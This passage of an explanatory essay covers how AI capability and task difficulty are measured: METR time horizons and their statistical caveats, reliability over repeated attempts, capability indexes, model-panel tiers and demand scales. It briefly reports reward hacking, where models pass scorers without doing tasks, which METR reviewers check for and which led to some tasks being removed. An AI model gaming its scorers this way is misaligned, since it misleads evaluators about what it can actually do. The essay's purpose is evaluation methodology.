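| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

The top five models average 85.8% when all 16 attempts must be correct. This stricter test of reliability magnifies small differences in accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about 4 points on a single attempt, but by almost 19 points when all 16 must be correct.

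Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This is a generous definition of ability, since a model that always solved three prompts in a family and never solved the fourth would have a ceiling of 100% and a reliability of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are mostly of this kind. It solved 97.9% of individual prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% all four times, so it is highly consistent, but it almost never solves about 11 of the prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, at 83.6% and 52.6%. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts it got wrong only sometimes.

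Some prompts that models always fail may be faulty or harder than they look. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three prompts. The researchers had checked that variant by hand, but the human baseline covered only the original prompts, so it doesn't show whether people find the variant easy.

Nobody measured people's reliability either. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because some are more careful than others and their mistakes would cluster. Still, the results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models at these tasks.

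Whether ceiling or reliability matters more depends on the use. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can let a model try 20 times and keep a version that passes. An attacker who needs only one success can also try repeatedly, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities should pay close attention to the ceiling. A hotel that lets an agent change bookings unsupervised needs reliability, because at 97% accuracy the agent would mishandle about 30 of every 1,000 requests.

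Tools make reliability harder to achieve. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that an agent can answer the same GAIA question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because it relies on live search results and a chain of reasoning steps. Kelly and colleagues left tools out of their benchmark so the scores would reflect the model alone. They cite research showing that agents' consistency from run to run has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

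## Difficulty measured as the time a skilled person needs

METR grades tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them, whereas GAIA's designers graded questions by the number of steps a person took to answer them. METR then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

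The main attraction of human time is that it provides a common unit for comparing very different models. GPT-2, released in 2019, would fail almost every task in a modern coding benchmark, and a 2026 model would pass almost every task that GPT-2 could attempt, so no single percentage score is useful for comparing them. Kwa and colleagues could still compare GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, with OpenAI's o3 from 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. They also criticise adversarial filtering because it biases comparisons with people.

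### How METR times people

The first version of the test had 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA supplied 66 single steps from a software developer's work, which take people 1 to 30 seconds each. HCAST supplied 97 longer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering tasks, each with a fixed rating of eight hours.

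| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from a list of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out from examples how to convert data files, and write a script that does it | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics card | 8 hours |

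METR times the tasks by paying professionals, known as baseliners, to attempt them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. An HCAST attempt succeeds if it reaches a target score, which is also the pass mark for models. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours.

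Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks (95%), but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (51%). METR sets aside the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person, which makes sense when people's times differ by multiples.

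When nobody has attempted a task or nobody has succeeded at it, METR has no valid time for it, so a researcher estimates one, sometimes with help from an expert. In the first version, 21 HCAST tasks had estimated times. METR also uses some times from trial runs that check whether a task works.

Baseliners usually know nothing about a project before they start. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them with new hires or freelance contractors, and warns that professionals who already know the project would probably be faster. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a model with a 12-hour horizon in contractors'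 time would have a horizon of 40 minutes to 2.4 hours in maintainers' time, and an employer who took "12 hours" to mean a day and a half of an experienced employee's work would greatly overestimate the model.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR runs each model about six to eight times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means passing the scorer without doing the task as intended. METR then has a success rate for every task and fits a curve to them:

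P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here P is the model's chance of passing a task, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that METR fixes difficulty in advance from human times, so it only has to estimate h and β for each model.

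The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the model passes half the time. An 80% pass rate means odds of 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. On a 30-hour task, the model's odds of passing are (12/30)^0.6, or 0.58, which is a 37% chance. The table compares this model with one that has the same 50% horizon but a steeper slope.

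| Human time | Pass rate if β = 0.6 | Pass rate if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |
| 100 hours | 22% | 11% |

The steeper model would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

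The gap widens at higher success rates. With a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Many tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random families, tasks and attempts from the data and refits the curve. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the confidence interval.

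A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

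### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). They calculated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a suite of 228 tasks, made by adding 73 tasks to the previous suite, removing 15 and changing 53. Many of the changes and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scorers or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on five of these, down from six. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

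Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed, some substantially.

| Model | 50% horizon, first version | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
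| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It moved to new testing software at the same time, but found this had only a small effect.

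Models soon reached the top of the new suite. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, which left few tasks that could show its limits. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

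METR published its next major update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require more judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

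### Noise in the human times

The curve treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from one person's timing or from an estimate. In March 2026 METR published an error analysis that estimated how far off these times are. METR compared the times of different people who had completed the same task and found that about 80% of single timings fell within a factor of three of the true length. For tasks that had both an estimate and a human timing, it found that about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four.

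For a task that truly takes two hours, METR might easily record 40 minutes or 6 hours if it timed one person, and half an hour or 8 hours if it relied on an estimate. If it timed four people who completed the task, 80% of averages should fall within a factor of about 1.7 of the true length, because the spread on a logarithmic scale halves. The error range for estimates is less certain for long tasks, because METR could check an estimate only where somebody had finished the task, and few people had finished the longest ones.

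Random errors in estimated task times probably make the strongest models' 50% horizons too high, instead of cancelling out. Suppose 20 tasks each take eight hours, but researchers' estimates range from 2 to 32 hours. A model that passes a task labelled 24 hours gets credit for 24-hour work, even though the task takes only eight. The tasks with the longest estimates are especially likely to be overestimated, and they matter most for the strongest models.

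The same noise makes 80% horizons too low. If METR labels a four-hour task as one hour, a strong model that passes nearly all true one-hour tasks may fail it, which lowers the model's success rate at one hour. The opposite error, labeling a 15-minute task as one hour, does little to raise the rate, because the model would probably have passed a real one-hour task anyway.

In one of two checks on how much overestimated task times affect its results, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so their long horizons don't depend on a few greatly overestimated tasks.

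The other method, called SIMEX, adds more noise to the task lengths and records how the horizon changes. METR then extends this relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. These figures are rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Overall, METR guesses that correcting for noise would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

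### The shape of the curve and the shortage of long tasks

Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures distort METR's curve. METR fits the curve that makes the observed results most likely, so a failure on a task with a predicted pass rate of 99.9% counts about ten times as heavily against a curve as a failure on a task with a predicted pass rate of 50%. A few careless failures on very short tasks therefore push the fit towards a shallower curve, which predicts more failures on easy tasks.

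A shallower curve also predicts more success on long tasks, and the suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so it provided little evidence to correct this for the strongest models. The shallower curve makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. To show the size of the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although the changed results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

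Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's analysis made the curves even shallower. The calculation penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization. Statisticians use such penalties to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but METR had no good reason to pull slopes towards zero. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR also tried about ten other curves and averages. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. METR then tested how well each method predicted a model's results on task families left out of the fit. The best method gave every model the same slope and put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

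A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because the model had done so well on five RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks these scores are probably genuine rather than a result of contamination, because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems.

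The table shows how much the choice of analysis matters for this one model.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as passes | 9 hours |
| The same slope for every model | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
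| Private tasks only, adjusting for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these are within METR's 95% interval, the last only barely. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method, and says it often amounts to a factor of two in either direction.

The earlier trend also gives some reason to think 12 hours was too high. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would have grown to about 8 hours by then. This is only a rough check, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours and a new model can be well ahead of the trend.

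### Counting the people who failed

METR's method leaves out failed human attempts, which pushes horizons in the opposite direction. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4 hours, and the other two give up after 6 hours. METR would record the geometric mean of 2 and 4, which is about 2 hours 50 minutes. But the other two would have needed more than 6 hours each, so the geometric mean for all four would be more than about 4 hours 7 minutes. METR's figure therefore understates both the length of the task and the horizon of a model that can do it half the time.

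*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for failed attempts, which raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. It also allowed for uncertainty in the human times, some of which come from very few people or from estimates, and this made the confidence intervals 14% wider.

These upward corrections might offset much of the downward correction for noise, but the two may overlap in complicated ways, so it would be wrong to simply multiply them together. How to treat a failure also depends on why it happened. Giving up after six hours of hard work is good evidence that the task is long, while quitting after ten minutes because the pay is poor is almost no evidence.

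*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes the bigger change of comparing models with the baseliners' own success rates. METR requires the same 50% success rate at every task length, even though people may also fail more often at longer tasks. If only 30% of baseliners complete a type of 16-hour task, a model that completes it 40% of the time outperforms them, but its 50% horizon could still be well under 16 hours. According to the paper, this comparison suggests that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

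METR gives these human success rates little weight because its baseliners had poor incentives to finish long tasks. One reply is that imperfect data about people are still a better guide to human level than an arbitrary percentage. This is reasonable if the question is whether models outperform METR's baseliners. But for an employer or a safety team, it matters more how models compare with professionals who have good reason to finish, and outperforming people who gave up is weak evidence about that.

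### Tasks that would take a month

Longer tasks would help METR measure stronger models, but human time may become a less meaningful unit as tasks grow. METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Debugging a complicated system for several hours counts as a single task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

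Cotra doubts that many month-long projects are of this second kind. One person might need a month to build an online shop, but a team could divide the work into a payment page, a stock list and so on. If most long projects break down into pieces of a few weeks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with other agents planning the work, assigning the pieces and keeping records. The difference between a one-month and a one-year horizon would then matter much less than one would expect from the numbers.

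Cotra expects that this wouldn't fully work, because projects benefit when everyone understands the whole. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could do without such understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need to complete it. By that measure, an easily divided project would be short, while a proof that depends on one long chain of ideas would stay long.

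### Why the trend is more reliable than a single horizon

Many of these errors affect all models in the same direction. If every human time were half its correct value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

ErnestScribbler's results support this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size would shift the forecast date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

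The trend would be wrong if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. Suppose the lengths of the one-hour tasks came from typical baseliners, and the lengths of the 16-hour tasks came from people who work twice as fast. The 16-hour tasks would take typical baseliners 32 hours, so a measured rise in the horizon from 1 hour to 16 (four doublings) would really be a rise from 1 hour to 32 (five doublings). If that rise took 20 months, the true doubling time would be four months instead of five. If the estimates were systematically too high for the longest tasks, progress would look faster than it is.

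Changing the tasks can alter the trend more than changing the analysis. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the SWE-bench estimates may be too low, especially for the easier tasks, which would make progress look faster. *weirdml time horizons* reports a doubling time of roughly five months on another benchmark, using human times estimated by language models.

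Growth is exponential on all these sets of tasks, with doubling times measured in months, but these can differ by a factor of two or more between sets. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is not linear, so even a perfectly measured doubling may not be an equally large step for models at every task length.

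## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

Every difficulty scale based on human results depends on tasks having roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people. If people need five minutes for one task and five hours for another, models should fail the longer task more often. Some exceptions are acceptable, because they matter less when an evaluator averages over many tasks. But a time horizon of four hours means very little if human time doesn't predict which tasks a model fails.

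Treating each doubling of a time horizon as equal progress requires a stronger assumption, that going from 4 minutes to 8 adds as much difficulty for models as going from 4 hours to 8. For software tasks, there is good evidence that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models, but also that each doubling does not add the same difficulty. Outside software, even the order of difficulty is in doubt.

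### Human time and AI difficulty in software

Nguyen and Fithian tested both assumptions in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's own method treats the logarithm of a task's human time as its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty, θ, partly from which systems passed it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here p is a system's chance of passing, α is its ability, and β is a slope that all the systems share. This is the item response curve written in terms of log-odds, except that θ now stands for difficulty. They estimated the link between difficulty and human time, t, together with the difficulties:

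θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a smooth curve that can bend but can't fall as tasks get longer. The two effects allow a group of similar tasks, or a single task, to be harder or easier than expected for its length. If METR's method were exactly right, f would be a straight line.

f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. Moving from a true horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

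Suppose a system passes half of all 3-minute tasks. If f is a straight line with the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, the system would pass only 20% of 30-minute tasks. If f is nearly flat, it might pass 45% of them, and an improvement of five percentage points would raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30.

The flat stretch may occur because people spend much of a short task reading instructions and finding their way around unfamiliar files. This could add ten minutes to a person's time without making the task much harder for a model, which reads quickly. As far as I know, nobody has tested this explanation.

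The fitting method probably doesn't fully explain the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four of them and predicted results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The curved version predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly GPT-4-era systems. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight versions nearly coincide.

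Over the whole range of tasks, the time a task takes people is still a good predictor of how hard it is for AI systems, although tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. If results depended only on a system's ability and a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so the all-or-nothing pattern in GPT-5's results is common among AI systems, for reasons that human completion time doesn't capture.

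The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect the line to stay straight beyond that length. Another flat stretch between one week and one month, for example, would let horizons grow very quickly with little improvement in ability.

### Human time outside software

METR compared time horizons across several domains in July 2025. It found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

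How hard a task is for people can differ greatly from how hard it is for models. People typically need about two minutes for each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* noted that the best systems of the time scored only a little over 40%, which suggests a horizon of under two minutes. Around the same time, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks. Yet models could already find information within seconds in texts that would take most people days to read.

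Human completion time can be a useful measure of difficulty within each domain even if models have different time horizons in different domains. If two-hour computer tasks are reliably harder for models than two-minute ones, evaluators can report a separate horizon for computer use. It is a more serious problem if human time doesn't predict models' success at all in some domain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak correlation between the two on questions about videos, and doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure there. This may be because a long video takes people a long time to watch even when the question about it is easy.

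The largest test outside software also found a weak relationship. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of model outputs on 6,648 kinds of work task. The tasks came from a US government database of occupations and all involved text. People with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each output without edits, and reported how long the task takes.

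Success fell only slightly as the time people need for a task increased. A tenfold increase in that time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with about 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. The table shows what these slopes imply for a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Human time | Slope on METR's tasks | Slope on the work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
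| 10 hours | 27% | 53% |
| 100 hours | 9% | 47% |

Mertens and colleagues also fitted the curve separately to each job family. In about half of the families, they found no statistically significant relationship between how long a task takes people and whether models succeed at it. A time horizon for those jobs would be close to meaningless, because longer tasks were not measurably harder for the models.

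Some of the flatness may come from measurement error. Workers reported the times themselves, and random errors in those reports make a slope look shallower than it is. But errors alone would need roughly four times the variance of the true times to flatten a slope fivefold, which seems like a lot. The choice of tasks may also contribute. The researchers kept only tasks where GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the worker's time, which probably removed some long tasks that models can't do.

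A shallow slope also makes horizons very sensitive to small improvements. At a success rate of 60%, a gain of only about 2 percentage points doubles the length of task that a model can do at that rate. Mertens and colleagues report that this length doubled every 2.7 months and that success rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year. Both figures describe the same progress, although the first sounds far more dramatic.

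### Human times estimated by models

Timing people is expensive, so some designers use difficulty scales that don't require human results. The smallest change is to keep human time as the unit but have models estimate it. *weirdml time horizons* reports that the creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, asked four models how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to score 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each problem.

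The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator had made his own estimates for three of the problems before seeing theirs. His were about a third as long for a score of 25% and an eighth as long for a score of 95%.

Based on the models' time estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. Adjusting all the times to match the creator's estimates made horizons three to eight times shorter, but lengthened the doubling time only from 4.8 to 5.7 months. As on METR's tasks, the trend is more trustworthy than the horizons, although no one has checked either by timing people on these problems.

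WeirdML is also evidence against a consistent link between human time and AI difficulty. GPT-5 had shorter time horizons for high scores than for low ones, so if a person would take equally long to reach 95% on one problem and 50% on another, GPT-5 was more likely to reach the 50%. WeirdML's creator suggests that a high score may depend on one clever idea, while a low score may only require a lot of routine code, which models write easily. Errors in the estimated times could also produce this pattern, but using his own shorter estimates for the high scores made the gap larger.

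### Tiers based on a panel of models

Another approach defines difficulty by how often a chosen group of models fails, without reference to people. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 256 tasks on a simulated phone. It ran eight models on every task and sorted the tasks into four tiers by the models' average success and partial progress. The easiest tier has 20 tasks, on which the models succeeded at least 75% of the time, and the hardest tier has 80 tasks.

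Such tiers fit the results of current models very well, but the reasoning is circular. All nine agents that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on each harder tier. This is close to guaranteed for a model that helped set the tiers, because its own failures put tasks in the harder ones. Wu and colleagues therefore call the tiers "diagnostic strata rather than intrinsic labels".

A better check is to test a model that played no part in setting the tiers. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 240 office tasks, such as building a spreadsheet and writing a report that agrees with it. The researchers defined a task's difficulty as 1 minus the average score of a fixed panel. For each type of file, they labelled the easiest 20% of tasks Easy, the next 30% Medium, the next 30% Hard and the last 20% Expert. The labels come from Sonnet 5's results, and the researchers did not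 use GLM 5.3 to set them. The table shows both models' average scores out of 100 in the same scaffold, Claude Code.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 85 | 39 | 16 | 2 | 34 |
| GLM 5.3 | 83 | 54 | 24 | 11 | 42 |

GLM 5.3's scores fall in the same order, so the tiers measure something the two models share. But GLM 5.3 outscores Sonnet 5 on every tier except Easy. We would expect this if some tasks were labelled Easy because Sonnet 5 happened to be unusually good at them, and others Expert because it was unusually bad at them. The tiers therefore exaggerate the differences in difficulty for any other model.

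The word "Expert" can also mislead, since no human expert helped choose those tasks. It means only that a task was among the hardest fifth for the panel of models. Tiers like these go out of date as models improve. If Liu and colleagues repeated the process with much stronger models, a fifth of the tasks would again be labelled Expert, even if the new panel solved nearly all of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

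A statistical model can avoid depending on one small panel by using results from many models and benchmarks at once. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI publishes for each AI model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

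where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. The equation treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The main advantage is that models don't have to take the same tests. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1.

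1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. Model B scores 73% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above A.
3. Model B scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is 2 units above B and 3 units above A.
4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 3 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities, difficulties and slopes for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 scores. Those scores covered about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark.

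These results can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150, but neither 2.65 nor 150 describes what GPT-5 can do.

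To make the numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues related them to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own results. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is encouraging, but capability and the horizon both rise with a model's release date, and any two quantities that grow steadily over time will correlate strongly.

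A single capability score also hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A software company choosing between them would learn more from the coding results than from the single score.

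Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are especially uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

### Rating what each task demands

Capability indexes and panel tiers measure a task's difficulty by who fails it, whereas demand scales are meant to measure difficulty from the task itself. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote criteria for 18 such scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover types of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written by some of the researchers' colleagues.

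In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The test might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Another puzzle gives four statements of the type "all A are B" or "no C are D" and asks how the first group is related to the last. It might be at level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other minds.

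One of the two remaining scales is volume, which depends on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so human time is only one of 18 ways a task can be demanding. Ten simple additions take about ten times as long as one but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. A model might fail the longer exercise only because it has ten chances to make a mistake. This could help explain why human time predicts difficulty well on some sets of tasks and badly on others, since longer tasks may require harder reasoning in one set and just more typing in another.

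Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on several scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their disagreements. Their agreed ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at an average of 0.86 across the scales.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, measured only on questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average score of 62% on the relevant questions. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Adding a new model to the comparison wouldn't change the ability either, whereas in an item response model it could change every model's estimate.

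The researchers then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models and measured the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Average result |
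|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, at 0.79, so the scales seem to capture something general about difficulty. The drop to 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks still matters, because users usually want predictions about tasks unlike those in any benchmark.

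The scales have no upper limit, but the available questions are limited in difficulty. The best models still passed many level 5 questions, so there was little data to show at what level their success rate would fall to half. When fitting the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial data point with a success rate of zero at level 20 and gave it as much weight as all the real data combined. Ability estimates above 5 depend partly on that choice, so harder questions are needed to measure the strongest models properly.

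### What counts as an equal step

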